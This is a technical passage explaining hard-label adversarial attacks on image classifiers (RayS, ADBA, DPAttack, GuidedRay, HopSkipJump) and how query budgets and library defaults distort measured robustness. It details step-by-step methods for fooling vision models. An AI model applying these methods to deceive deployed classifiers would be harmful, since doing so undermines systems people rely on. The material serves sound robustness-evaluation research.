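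The gap grows with the number of input values. For a flat boundary, the best l2 perturbation changes each value in proportion to its influence, while the best l-infinity perturbation changes every value by the same amount. If the influences of 3,072 values follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, the largest is about 3.7 times the typical size, and the largest change in the best l2 perturbation is about three times that in the best l-infinity perturbation.

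Stopping the attack early gives a worse result. Starting from (0.30, −0.10) with the same four random vectors, the l2 version of HopSkipJump ends its first iteration at about (0.121, 0.018). This point's l2 distance is close to the smallest possible, but it is still over the limit of 0.1.

The ray attacks still work poorly for l-infinity when g measures the largest change instead of the l2 distance. Near the best l-infinity direction, all the entries of d have almost the same size. With thousands of entries, a random Gaussian tilt will almost certainly make at least one of them larger. The largest entry determines the distance, so nearly every tilt increases the distance, including tilts that turn the ray towards the boundary. The signs are therefore almost all +1 and carry very little information. RayS avoids this problem by considering only directions whose entries all have the same size.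 Boundary Attack has a similar difficulty, since its sideways moves preserve the l2 distance but may increase the largest change.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. OPT's median l2 distance fell from 2.07 after 1,000 queries to 0.29 after 20,000, but its median l-infinity distance fell only from 0.128 to 0.073. Boundary Attack's l-infinity distance fell further over the same range, from 0.127 to 0.019, but it was still 0.105 after 5,000 queries, when the l-infinity version of HopSkipJump had reached 0.008. A tester who relied on OPT with 20,000 queries per image and the usual perturbation limit of 0.031 would therefore have counted more than half of the images as robust, even though the network had no defence.

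## How does a search over sign patterns find small l-infinity perturbations?

For a flat boundary, the best l-infinity perturbation changes every input value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. A direction is then a list of plus and minus ones, one for each input value. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses this idea in a hard-label attack that searches over these lists directly, without estimating a gradient. ADBA, DPAttack and GuidedRay are later variations on this search.

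### Why corners are good candidates

The perturbations that change every value by exactly ε are the corners of the l-infinity ball. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat near the image. Let m be the lead of the true class over its closest rival, and let w_i be the amount by which this lead falls when value i rises by one unit. If every value changes by r, with the signs in d, the lead falls by r times the sum of the products w_i d_i. The boundary distance, measured as the largest change to any value, is therefore

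$$g(d)=\frac{m}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i},\qquad d\in\{-1,+1\}^n ,$$

as long as the sum is positive. Otherwise, the ray never reaches the boundary. The sum is largest when every d_i has the same sign as w_i, and no other perturbation with the same largest change lowers the lead further. The ray towards that corner thus reaches the boundary at the smallest possible l-infinity distance. For the toy classifier, the formula gives the familiar 2/(15 + 10) = 0.08 along (1, 1).

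Real decision boundaries curve, and Chen and Gu also rely on a 2019 observation by Moon and colleagues that PGD's perturbations lie mostly at corners. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because PGD itself pushes values towards the corners by moving each one a fixed amount and clipping it at the limit. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes the optimum as proved to lie at a corner, which is true for a flat boundary but not in general. Suppose that the toy classifier also misclassified a small disc of radius 0.02 around the change (0.05, 0). Every point in the disc would be within the limit of 0.1, but a search along the four corner rays would never find it, because the nearest ray passes about 0.035 from the disc's centre.

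Restricting the search to corners still leaves more than 10^924 directions for a CIFAR-10 image. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) had already shown how a score-based attack can avoid trying them all. In the sum above, each sign affects only its own term, so an attacker can choose each sign separately. The paper's attack, SignHunter, uses this to reduce the search from 2^n sign vectors to a number of queries proportional to n. With that many queries, it does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes a single step of size ε along the signs of the gradient. SignHunter can measure whether flipping some signs raises or lowers the loss, but a hard-label attacker has to get this information from the boundary.

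### RayS step by step

RayS keeps a current best direction and a best radius, at which the model gives a wrong label along that direction. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Flip all the signs in one block of the best direction.
2. Query the model once, at the best radius along the new direction. Chen and Gu call this the fast check.
3. If the label is correct, discard the new direction and go on to the next block.
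4. If the label is wrong, use binary search between zero and the best radius to find the boundary, and keep the new direction with its smaller radius.

Sign-OPT makes almost the same one-query test, but combines 200 results into a gradient estimate. RayS acts on each result immediately, and runs a binary search only if the flip passes the test, which means the new direction is likely to be an improvement. Most flips fail and use only one query.

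At stage s, counting from zero, RayS divides the list of signs into 2^s blocks, so it first flips the whole list, then each half, then each quarter. On a flat boundary, flipping a block helps exactly when the sum of w_i d_i over that block is negative, meaning its present signs do more harm than good. Large blocks are useful because neighbouring gradient entries tend to be similar, so one flip can correct many signs at once. Chen and Gu's code flattens the image before dividing it, so at the stage with 32 blocks, each block of a CIFAR-10 image covers three rows of pixels, usually in one colour.

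The attack starts with a direction of all ones and an infinite radius. It flips every sign before its first query, so the first direction it tests is all minus ones. Because the code clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, this query is a completely black image.

On the toy classifier, the search needs five fast checks and two binary searches:

| Direction tested | Radius of the fast check | Label | Best radius afterwards |
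|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | infinite, clipped to a black image | A | none yet |
| (−1, 1) | infinite, clipped | A | none yet |
| (1, −1) | infinite, clipped | C | 0.267 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.267 | A | 0.267 |
| (1, 1) | 0.267 | B | 0.08 |

The third check finds a wrong label, and the binary search places the boundary with class C at 0.267. Flipping the second sign then gives (1, 1), and another binary search finds the smallest possible distance. At the code's precision, the whole attack takes 25 queries.

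The pseudocode printed in the RayS paper swaps the two branches of the binary search, but the code has them the right way round. In the correct version, if the label at the midpoint is wrong, the boundary is closer, so the midpoint becomes the new outer end of the range. If the label is still correct, the midpoint becomes the new inner end. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would move inwards whenever it found a correct label. Whenever the boundary lay in the outer half of the range, the search would close in on the original image and return a distance near zero, so even a robust model would appear to have almost no robustness.

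The radius also needs converting. RayS divides each direction by its l2 length, which is √n for a list of n signs, so a radius r changes each value by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4, so a perturbation limit of 0.031 corresponds to a radius of about 1.72. A tester who compared the raw radius with 0.031 would count almost every image as robust. The code avoids this error by measuring the largest change in the final image, after clipping.

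The binary search stops when the range is no wider than 0.001 in RayS's own units, or about 0.00002 per pixel value. Starting from a radius of 1.72, this takes 11 queries. Apart from this precision and the query budget, the user has almost nothing to set, since RayS has no step size, number of random vectors or surrogate loss. Testers therefore cannot weaken the attack by tuning it badly, as happened to the white-box attack in some of the earlier comparisons. The search also makes no random choices, so two testers who run the code on the same deterministic model should get the same result.

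### A local optimum, and only an upper bound

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a direction d that no single sign flip can improve:

$$g(d)\le g(d')\quad\text{for every } d'\in\{-1,+1\}^n \text{ that differs from } d \text{ in at most one sign.}$$

When the attack ends at d, no single sign flip can give a smaller distance, because the attack would have found that flip on its next pass through the signs. This proof covers the simple version that always flips one sign at a time, but the version with blocks eventually reaches single signs too.

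On a CIFAR-10 image, the code tries 3,583 larger blocks before it first flips a single sign, and a full pass over single signs takes another 3,072 checks, so it needs at least 6,655 queries even if no flip leads to a binary search. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, 10,000 queries are not enough to reach blocks of fewer than 19 values. Most attacks therefore stop before the theorem applies. The limited precision of the binary search is also a problem. Near a radius of 1.72 on a flat boundary, a typical single flip changes the distance by about 0.001, which is the smallest change the search can resolve.

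A direction that no single flip improves may still be much worse than the best one. Suppose a model with two input values has a boundary at distance 0.08 along (−1, −1) and 0.05 along (1, 1), and classifies every point along the two mixed directions correctly. RayS tests (−1, −1) first and keeps it. Each later flip changes one sign and leads to a mixed direction, which fails the check, so the attack never tests (1, 1). With a perturbation limit of 0.06, it would miss an adversarial example along (1, 1), even though that direction is in its search space. This cannot happen on a flat boundary, because each sign can be corrected separately.

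The theorem also depends on the fast check, which assumes that each ray crosses the boundary only once. Chen and Gu write that a direction that fails the check "can only be worse" than the current one. But a model might misclassify only the points between 0.02 and 0.03 along a ray. If the current best radius is 0.08, the query at 0.08 returns the correct label, and RayS discards the direction even though it has an adversarial example at 0.02.

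The binary search can also miss a nearer crossing, so OPT first tests points at intervals along the ray. RayS skips these tests to save queries. Its final radius is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary along the chosen ray, and also on the distance to the nearest adversarial example in any direction. If RayS finds nothing within ε, it may have missed a crossing, stopped at a poor local optimum or run out of queries.

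### Comparing two directions without measuring either

Early in the search, most boundary distances are far above the limit, and the attacker gains little from knowing them precisely. ADBA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, uses the same stages of shrinking blocks but does not measure exact distances. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the current radius. If the label is correct for both, it keeps the old direction. If only one candidate gives a wrong label, it adopts that candidate and keeps the radius the same.

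If both candidate directions give wrong labels, the attack tries a smaller radius. Suppose the current radius is 0.40 and both candidates also succeed at 0.20. The attack tries 0.10, where both fail, and then 0.15, where only one succeeds. The boundary is then at most 0.15 away along the successful direction. It is more than 0.15 away along the other, provided each ray crosses the boundary only once. The attack keeps the successful direction with a radius of 0.15, without locating either boundary exactly.

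A refinement called ADBA-md chooses the test radius more carefully. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the test radius. If the two distances are independent, exactly one candidate succeeds with probability

$$2a(1-a),$$

which is at most one half, at a = 1/2. The best test radius is therefore the median of the distribution of boundary distances. An attempt then separates the candidates half the time, so the attack needs two attempts on average. Each attempt uses two queries, for a total of four. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a binary search in RayS at about ten.

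ADBA-md estimates the median from a curve fitted to measured boundary distances. Most candidates that beat the current direction beat it only slightly, so the fitted median is at about 73% of the current radius instead of 50%. The two distances are not really independent, but the estimate of four queries is still fairly accurate. On six undefended ImageNet models, ADBA-md used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 when the attack tried midpoints.

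The median rule shrinks the radius more slowly, so the attack needed up to 18% more comparisons, but it still used fewer queries overall. Against ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, RayS averaged 1,244 queries per success, ADBA 769 and ADBA-md 686. The saving matters most to an attacker who has to pay for each query or avoid attention. ADBA is less useful to a tester who wants to know how far each image is from the boundary, because it stops as soon as its radius is within ε and its intermediate radii are only rough upper bounds.

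### How sign flipping relates to the gradient

RayS computes no gradient, but on a flat boundary the direction it looks for is the sign of one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the paper that introduced DPAttack, tries to make this connection precise. Its first theorem is about guessing. Take any unit vector, such as the normalised gradient, and draw m lists of signs at random. At least one of them has a cosine of ζ or more with that vector, with probability 1 − δ or higher, if

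$$m\;\ge\;\ln(1/\delta)\;e^{C n \zeta^2}$$

for some constant C ≥ 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with C = 1, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, the right-hand side is about 1.5 × 10^13. (The paper prints 1.5^13, which would be only about 195.) The formula is generous. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the cosine of a random direction is close to normally distributed, which puts the number needed for an even chance at about 50 million. Either figure is far beyond any practical query budget.

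The paper presents this theorem as a result about the simple version of RayS, but the theorem describes independent random draws. RayS instead builds each direction on the last, which makes a large difference. On a flat boundary, once the attack has any direction that reaches the boundary, one pass over the 3,072 individual signs corrects all the wrong ones. If the gradient has Gaussian entries, the resulting direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient.

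The second theorem is about RayS with blocks. Let L be the cross-entropy loss, G_max an upper bound on the size of its gradient entries and d̂ the final list of signs. Then

$$\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla L(x,y)\bigr)^{\top}\hat d\;\ge\;\frac{\|\nabla L(x,y)\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi),\qquad \varpi=\frac{\sum_{l}\eta_l}{\|\nabla L(x,y)\|_1}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of signs that agree with the gradient minus the number that disagree. On the right, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. A block's influence is the same sum taken over the entries in that block, and the error η_l is the difference in influence between the block the attack chose at stage l and the best available block. The bound is strongest when the errors are small and the gradient entries are similar in size. For 3,072 Gaussian entries, even with no errors, the theorem guarantees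 only that about 61% of the signs are right.

A perturbation can change a label even if its signs only partly match the gradient's. The DPAttack paper cites evidence from SignHunter that recovering the signs of the largest 20 to 30% of gradient entries gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the proof of the second theorem wrongly concludes that flipping blocks with more influence changes the loss more, when it has only shown that a block's influence limits how much a flip can change the loss. For example, if a block starts with all plus signs and its four gradient entries are 4, 3, −3 and −4, its influence is 14, but flipping all four signs leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. The proof also assumes that RayS picks nearly the best block at each stage, but RayS goes through the blocks in a fixed order and accepts every flip that brings the boundary closer.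 The theorem is better read as an explanation of why sign flipping tends to work than as a guarantee for a particular network.

### Could masking mislead a sign search?

If RayS approximates the sign of a gradient, its vulnerability to gradient masking, the problem hard-label attacks are supposed to avoid, depends on where that gradient is evaluated. The paper defines a block's influence at the boundary point that the attack has reached, but states the theorem for the gradient at the original image. The gradient signs at these two points are much the same on a smooth, nearly flat loss surface, but can differ greatly under gradient masking.

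When the toy classifier's logits are multiplied by 1,000, the computed gradient at the original input is (0, 0), so the theorem's right-hand side is undefined. At the boundary point u = v = 0.08, classes A and B each have a probability of one half, and the gradient is (7500, 5000), which has the correct signs. The zero gradient at the input has no effect on RayS, which uses only labels. If the gradient at the input pointed the wrong way, FGSM would follow it and fail. RayS keeps a flip only when the new direction gives a wrong label at the current radius, so misleading gradient signs would not influence which flips it keeps.

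The theorem gives no guarantee in these cases, because its proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that its slope at one point predicts its value some distance away. But it does not show that RayS would fail either. RayS can also be stronger than FGSM, which takes one step and is usually weaker than PGD, because RayS compares actual boundary distances and can follow a boundary that curves away from the original gradient. A defence is more likely to mislead a sign search through the shape of its boundary, for example if rays cross it several times.

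### Starting from the image's own frequencies

DPAttack changes the search's initial direction and its division into blocks. An all-ones start brightens or darkens every pixel together, which networks tolerate fairly well. DPAttack instead builds its initial direction from the image, without any queries. It divides the image into small squares and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to express each square as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from square to square, draws random noise with the same variances, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs as the initial direction.

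The reasoning is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies at which natural images vary most. To test this, the DPAttack paper added noise at one frequency at a time to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the rise in the loss with the variance of clean images at that frequency. For a vision transformer, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the brightness channel and the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness. For an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, it was 0.70 in brightness and negative in both colour channels.

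On an undefended ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along DPAttack's initial direction, compared with 0.518 along RayS's and 0.354 along ADBA's. Many images must therefore be close to the limit of 0.05 before the search begins. The full attack also compares several sizes of square and tries a second start made of randomly coloured squares, because no single choice is best for every model. Choosing the size takes about 15 queries per image on standard models and 25 on adversarially trained ones.

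The new initial direction needs a different division into blocks. RayS cuts the list of signs into equal parts, which can split a patch of equal signs or combine parts of two patches. The contributions within such a block may then cancel, as in the example with the four gradient entries. DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs in its initial direction as one unit and groups these units into larger blocks. For an ImageNet image, this reduces about 150,000 signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares. DPAttack then compares blocks in pairs, much as ADBA does.

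The paper's theory for this step is less convincing than its experiments. It bounds the number of flips by counting how many of the initial runs touch each patch of equal signs in the true gradient. In convolutional networks, the strongest gradient entries change sign at almost every pixel, so the patches in question were about one pixel wide. A one-pixel patch can touch only one run, whatever the initial direction, so the measured count was close to the apparent ideal of one. If that run also covers other pixels, flipping it changes their signs too.

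The experiments separate the effect of the start from that of the blocks:

| Success rate after 500 queries (%) | Equal blocks, as in ADBA | Blocks that follow the start |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, all-ones start | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Vision transformer, DPAttack's start | 77.0 | 85.5 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50, all-ones start | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50, DPAttack's start | 37.0 | 50.5 |

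On the adversarially trained network, the new start improved the attack when the blocks followed its sign pattern and made it worse when they did not. An all-ones start has no pattern to follow, so both kinds of block give the same result.

Against adversarially trained models, DPAttack's advantage over RayS is modest. The paper's tests used 200 images from each dataset and allowed 1,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, the success rate was 44.5% for RayS, 45.0% for ADBA, 50.5% for DPAttack with the fixed square size that had performed best on average, and 48.5% for DPAttack with a size chosen separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 20.5%, 20.0%, 22.5% and 21.0%. On that dataset, RayS and the better version of DPAttack differ by four images, too few to show that one attack is stronger. HopSkipJump succeeded on 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.5% of ImageNet images,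 so the change from continuous directions to sign patterns made far more difference than the later refinements.

The better start helps most when queries are scarce. On an undefended ResNet-50, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA and 16.5% for RayS, but all three reached 100% with 5,000 queries. A robustness tester can usually run thousands of queries per image, and so has less to gain from DPAttack than an outside attacker does.

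### Sign patterns for a chosen wrong label

RayS is poorly suited to targeted attacks, since a ray from the image will usually reach some wrong class but may never reach the chosen one. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the initial direction from a picture that the model already assigns to the chosen class. It subtracts the original image from this picture and keeps the signs of the differences. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the resulting rays reached the chosen class, compared with 0.5% of rays built from pictures of other classes.

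Nine out of ten such rays still miss, so GuidedRay makes many variants of the picture by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours. It tests each resulting direction with a single query, at the radius where the perturbation has the same l2 length as the difference between the variant and the original image. It discards any direction that fails, even though that direction might have reached the class at another radius. When a direction succeeds, GuidedRay continues with the ordinary RayS search.

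On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay produced the chosen label for 81.0% of images and RayS for 38.9%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images with one example picture and 77.4% with thirty, while RayS never succeeded. Yuan and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained in different ways. GuidedRay's success rate was 5.7% on each, compared with at most 1.3% for HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and two other attacks that started from the same example picture.

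## How does the query or step budget change the measured robustness?

An attack that runs for longer can only find more adversarial examples, so every measured robust accuracy depends on how long the attack ran. Let T_i be the number of queries after which an attack first finds an adversarial example for image i within the perturbation limit, with T_i infinite if it never does. With a query budget of q, the measured robust accuracy on N test images is

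$$R(q)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{the model gets image } i \text{ right and } T_i>q\,\}.$$

Let R(q) be the robust accuracy measured with a budget of q queries or steps. R(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, and R(q) is never below the true robust accuracy. As q grows, R(q) can fall but not rise, provided that the tester keeps every adversarial example the attack finds. A tester who checks only the final point of a PGD run can miss an adversarial example that the run passed through earlier.

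Measured robustness can also level off well above the true value as the budget grows. On the toy classifier with its logits multiplied by 1,000, PGD never moves the input, so the input counts as robust whether the attack runs for ten steps or ten million. A plateau shows that a larger budget would help this attack little, but another attack may still succeed.

### What one step costs

Papers and software often give the length of an attack in steps, but a step means something different in each attack. A PGD step takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A label query takes one forward pass. One iteration of RayS uses a single query if the sign flip fails the fast check, or about 12 in total if it passes, because a binary search follows.

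HopSkipJump's steps become more expensive as the attack proceeds. Step t uses 100√t queries to estimate a direction, about 24 for the binary search on a CIFAR-10 image, and a few more to choose the step size. Ignoring those last few, T steps cost about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(100\sqrt{t}+24\right)\;\approx\;\tfrac{200}{3}\,T^{3/2}+50\sqrt{T}+24\,T$$

queries. Twenty-six steps therefore take about 10,000 queries, and 50 steps about 25,000. Doubling the number of steps from 25 to 50 multiplies the queries by 2.7.

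Giving PGD and a hard-label attack the same number of model calls doesn't make the comparison fair, because one gradient carries far more information than one label. A hundred steps are enough for most PGD runs, but a hard-label attack has made little progress after a hundred queries. It makes more sense to run each attack until a larger budget barely changes the measured robustness.

### Default settings in attack libraries

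Many testers use an attack library's default settings, which vary widely. Foolbox, an open-source Python library, runs l-infinity PGD for 40 steps and Boundary Attack for up to 25,000. HopSkipJump runs for 50 steps in heart-library's *Source code for heart_library.attacks.evasion.hop_skip_jump*. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gives GeoDA, another hard-label attack, 4,000 "iterations". GeoDA divides these among its steps, so each iteration is roughly one query. Chen and Gu's code for RayS stops at 10,000 queries by default, although they used 40,000 for defended networks.

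| Attack | Default length | Approximate cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD in Foolbox | 40 steps | 40 forward and 40 backward passes |
| GeoDA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 4,000 iterations | 4,000 queries |
| RayS in Chen and Gu's code | 10,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
| Boundary Attack in Foolbox | 25,000 steps | 25,000 queries |
| HopSkipJump in heart-library | 50 steps | 25,000 queries |

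Some of these defaults are too short for a robustness test. Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50 before it converged, so 25,000 steps cover about 2% of that. Foolbox's PGD starts at a random point in the box and moves each value by ε/30 per step, or 1.33ε over 40 steps. A value that starts at one edge needs to move 2ε to reach the other, which would take 60 steps. If the gradient signs never change, about a third of the values are still short of the edge when the attack stops, and the perturbation has about 89% of its possible effect.

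The default norm can matter more than the number of steps. HopSkipJump in heart-library and GeoDA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox minimise the l2 distance by default. A tester who wants an l-infinity result but forgets to change this setting can miss adversarial examples within the l-infinity limit, however many queries the attack uses.

HopSkipJump's parameter for the maximum number of evaluations applies to each direction estimate separately, so it is also easy to misread as a budget for the whole attack. heart-library sets it to 10,000, but the estimate at step 50 uses only about 700 queries, so a default run never reaches the maximum. Chen and colleagues warn about the same parameter in their own code, and tell anyone comparing attacks to add a counter for the total number of queries. When amir1m asked how to obtain this total in *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion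 attacks*, the reply was that the attacks had no counter for model evaluations. The query total in a paper may therefore be only an estimate unless the tester wrapped the model in a counter.

### Undefended networks that look robust

An undefended network has a true robust accuracy near zero at the usual perturbation limits, so its measured robust accuracy shows how far an attack still has to go. Chen and colleagues recorded the median l-infinity distance that each attack had reached after a given number of queries:

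| Median l-infinity distance | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack's median perturbation was still above the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) after 5,000 queries, so most images would have counted as robust. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had found adversarial examples within that limit for about 70% of images, a rate that Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had still not converged after 25,000 queries, when Chen and colleagues stopped because of limited computing resources.

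Chen and Gu compared four hard-label attacks on undefended networks, with 1,000 correctly classified images and at most 10,000 queries per image. They used perturbation limits of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The last column of the table follows from their results and gives the average number of queries over all attacked images, counting each failure as 10,000:

| Network and attack | Success rate (%) | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
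|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OPT | 31.0 | 2,253 | 7,599 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 60.1 | 2,601 | 5,553 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 99.7 | 1,022 | 1,049 |
| CIFAR-10, RayS | 99.8 | 793 | 811 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, OPT | 14.2 | 1,345 | 8,771 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Sign-OPT | 36.0 | 3,104 | 7,517 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | 19.9 | 750 | 8,159 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, RayS | 99.8 | 574 | 593 |

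The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.5% of unaltered images correctly. Measured robust accuracy is this figure multiplied by the attack's failure rate, so it would have been about 57% under OPT. The adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. A tester who relied on OPT alone could therefore conclude that a network with no defence was more robust than one trained to resist attacks.

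The 19.9% success rate that Chen and Gu reported for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues. They also attacked a pre-trained 50-layer ResNet and reached a median distance of 0.017 after only 5,000 queries, which implies a success rate above 50% at a limit of 0.05. Chen and colleagues used only 100 images, from ten classes, but the gap is too large for the choice of images to be a likely explanation. The two groups may have run the attack differently, since their CIFAR-10 results agree well. The 19.9% may therefore reflect one particular run more than the attack itself, and it would be unwise to use it as evidence that HopSkipJump fails on large images.

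### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers often summarise efficiency as the average number of queries per successful attack. By this measure, OPT looks more efficient than Sign-OPT on both networks, although it succeeded at most about half as often. Chen and Gu point out that this is because OPT succeeds only on the most vulnerable images, which need few queries under any attack. Sign-OPT also succeeds on harder images, which raise its average.

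Including the failures reverses the order. The average over all images has a simple relation to the budget curve. If S(q) is the share of attacked images for which the attack has not yet succeeded after q queries, and B is the query budget, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,B)=\int_0^B S(q)\,dq ,$$

where n is the number of attacked images. The average is the area under the curve, so a lower value means that the curve fell earlier or further. It still depends on B. With a budget of 1,000,000 queries, each failure would count for a hundred times as much, and the averages would mostly reflect the failure rates.

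### Why RayS levels off

Chen and Gu found that the robust accuracy of five defended CIFAR-10 networks under RayS stopped falling noticeably after around 10,000 iterations. The order in which RayS tests blocks of signs suggests why. On a CIFAR-10 image, the code finishes its first pass through the individual signs after 6,655 checks (it would take 7,167 with the published pseudocode, which divides the blocks slightly differently). It then only repeats this pass, with 3,072 checks each time, so the second pass ends after 9,727.

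The first of these passes is enough on a flat boundary. On a gently curved one, the second pass can still correct signs whose effect changed during the search. By about 10,000 iterations, few single sign flips should still bring the boundary closer, and RayS has no other kind of move. The plateau therefore occurs about where RayS should reach a local optimum. More queries would add little, but an attack with a different starting direction or a different kind of move might still find adversarial examples.

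Ten thousand RayS iterations can take many more than 10,000 queries, because each successful check leads to a binary search. A rough estimate assumes a flat boundary where the influences of the input values are independent and Gaussian. At each stage, RayS splits blocks whose combined effect already helps the attack. If the halves of a block are independent, each has a one-in-four chance of working against the attack, in which case flipping it helps. About a quarter of the checks therefore take 12 queries and the rest take one, for an average of 3.75. The first full pass would then take about 25,000 queries, and a budget of 10,000 would run out while RayS was still flipping pairs of values. Neighbouring gradient entries in real networks tend to be similar, which should make successful flips rarer and reduce the number of queries. Even so, Chen and Gu's budget of 40,000 for defended networks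 looks much safer than the default of 10,000.

On ImageNet, a budget of 10,000 queries stops RayS at a much coarser stage of its search than on CIFAR-10. RayS needs 8,151 checks to get through blocks of 37 values, and its first full pass down to single values would take about 337,000, roughly fifty times as many as on CIFAR-10. It nevertheless succeeded on 99.8% of images against the undefended ResNet-50, and half of its successes took fewer than 300 queries, when the blocks still held at least 588 values each. A coarse pattern of signs is evidently enough to fool an undefended network, but a defended one may require a finer pattern than RayS can reach with the same budget. The plateau on CIFAR-10 therefore does not justify using 10,000 queries, or even 40,000, on a defended ImageNet classifier.

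### Average decision boundary distance

Robust accuracy records only whether an image's adversarial example is inside the perturbation limit. Chen and Gu also report the average decision boundary distance, or ADBD, which they define as the average l-infinity distance from all test images to their nearest decision boundaries. In practice, a tester computes

$$\mathrm{ADBD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i^{*}-x_i\|_\infty ,$$

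where x_i* is the misclassified point that the attack ends with for image x_i. Like the radius that RayS returns, this is only an upper bound, and it depends on the attack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Chen and Gu obtained 0.202 with Sign-OPT, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.038 with RayS.

Average decision boundary distance (ADBD) does not depend on ε, and it includes the images for which no adversarial example within ε was found. PGD in its usual form cannot measure ADBD, because it searches only within ε of each image. The average size of PGD's successful perturbations is not a substitute, because in Chen and Gu's tests it was always very close to the ε limit of 0.031.

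Average decision boundary distance (ADBD) is also useful for choosing a query budget. If more queries reduce an image's boundary distance from 0.08 to 0.04, the image still counts as robust at a perturbation limit of 0.031, so robust accuracy stays the same. But ADBD falls, which shows the attack is still making progress and might soon cross the limit.

Because ADBD is an average, it can hide important differences. Suppose one model has boundary distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10 on four images, and another has 0.035 on all four. The first has the higher ADBD, at 0.04, but an attacker limited to perturbations of 0.031 can fool it on three images and cannot fool the second on any. Chen and Gu's public ranking of defences has less extreme examples. Two defences have the same robust accuracy of 62.1% under RayS but ADBDs of 0.0450 and 0.0426, and two others have the same ADBD of 0.0403 but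 robust accuracies of 57.3% and 55.1%.

ADBD also depends on how the code handles special cases. An image that the model already misclassifies gets a distance close to zero, so the average mixes ordinary errors with adversarial ones. If RayS never finds a misclassified point, the code uses the distance to an all-white picture, which is close to 1 for most photographs. One such image in a thousand adds about 0.001 to the average. Plotting the attack success rate against the perturbation limit, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids these problems by showing the whole distribution.

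### Ruling out masking with a few thousand queries

Some recent papers include a short gradient-free test to show that their defence does not rely on gradient masking. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) protects a malware detector by rounding its input features more coarsely when the detector is uncertain. The defence estimates this uncertainty by running the network ten times with some of its units randomly switched off. Both rounding and randomness can make gradients useless, so masking is a serious possibility.

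Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tested the defence with HopSkipJump, using at most 3,000 queries per sample, and with Square Attack, a score-based attack, using at most 5,000. HopSkipJump had a success rate of 18.7% and Square Attack 24.3%, compared with 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient-based attacks. They concluded that the robustness was genuine and did not come from gradient masking.

The query budget was too small to support this conclusion. By the formula above, 3,000 queries allow about 11 steps of HopSkipJump. The reported averages also suggest that the attacks would have succeeded more often with more queries. HopSkipJump used 1,923 queries on average. If failed attacks used their full budget, this average must cover only successes, because including the failures would raise it to at least 2,439. If the success rate had been levelling off, the average would have been below half the budget, or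 1,500 queries, so successes were at least as common late in the run as early on. The same reasoning applies to Square Attack, which averaged 2,847 queries out of 5,000. By contrast, RayS's successes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network used an average of 8% of its budget.

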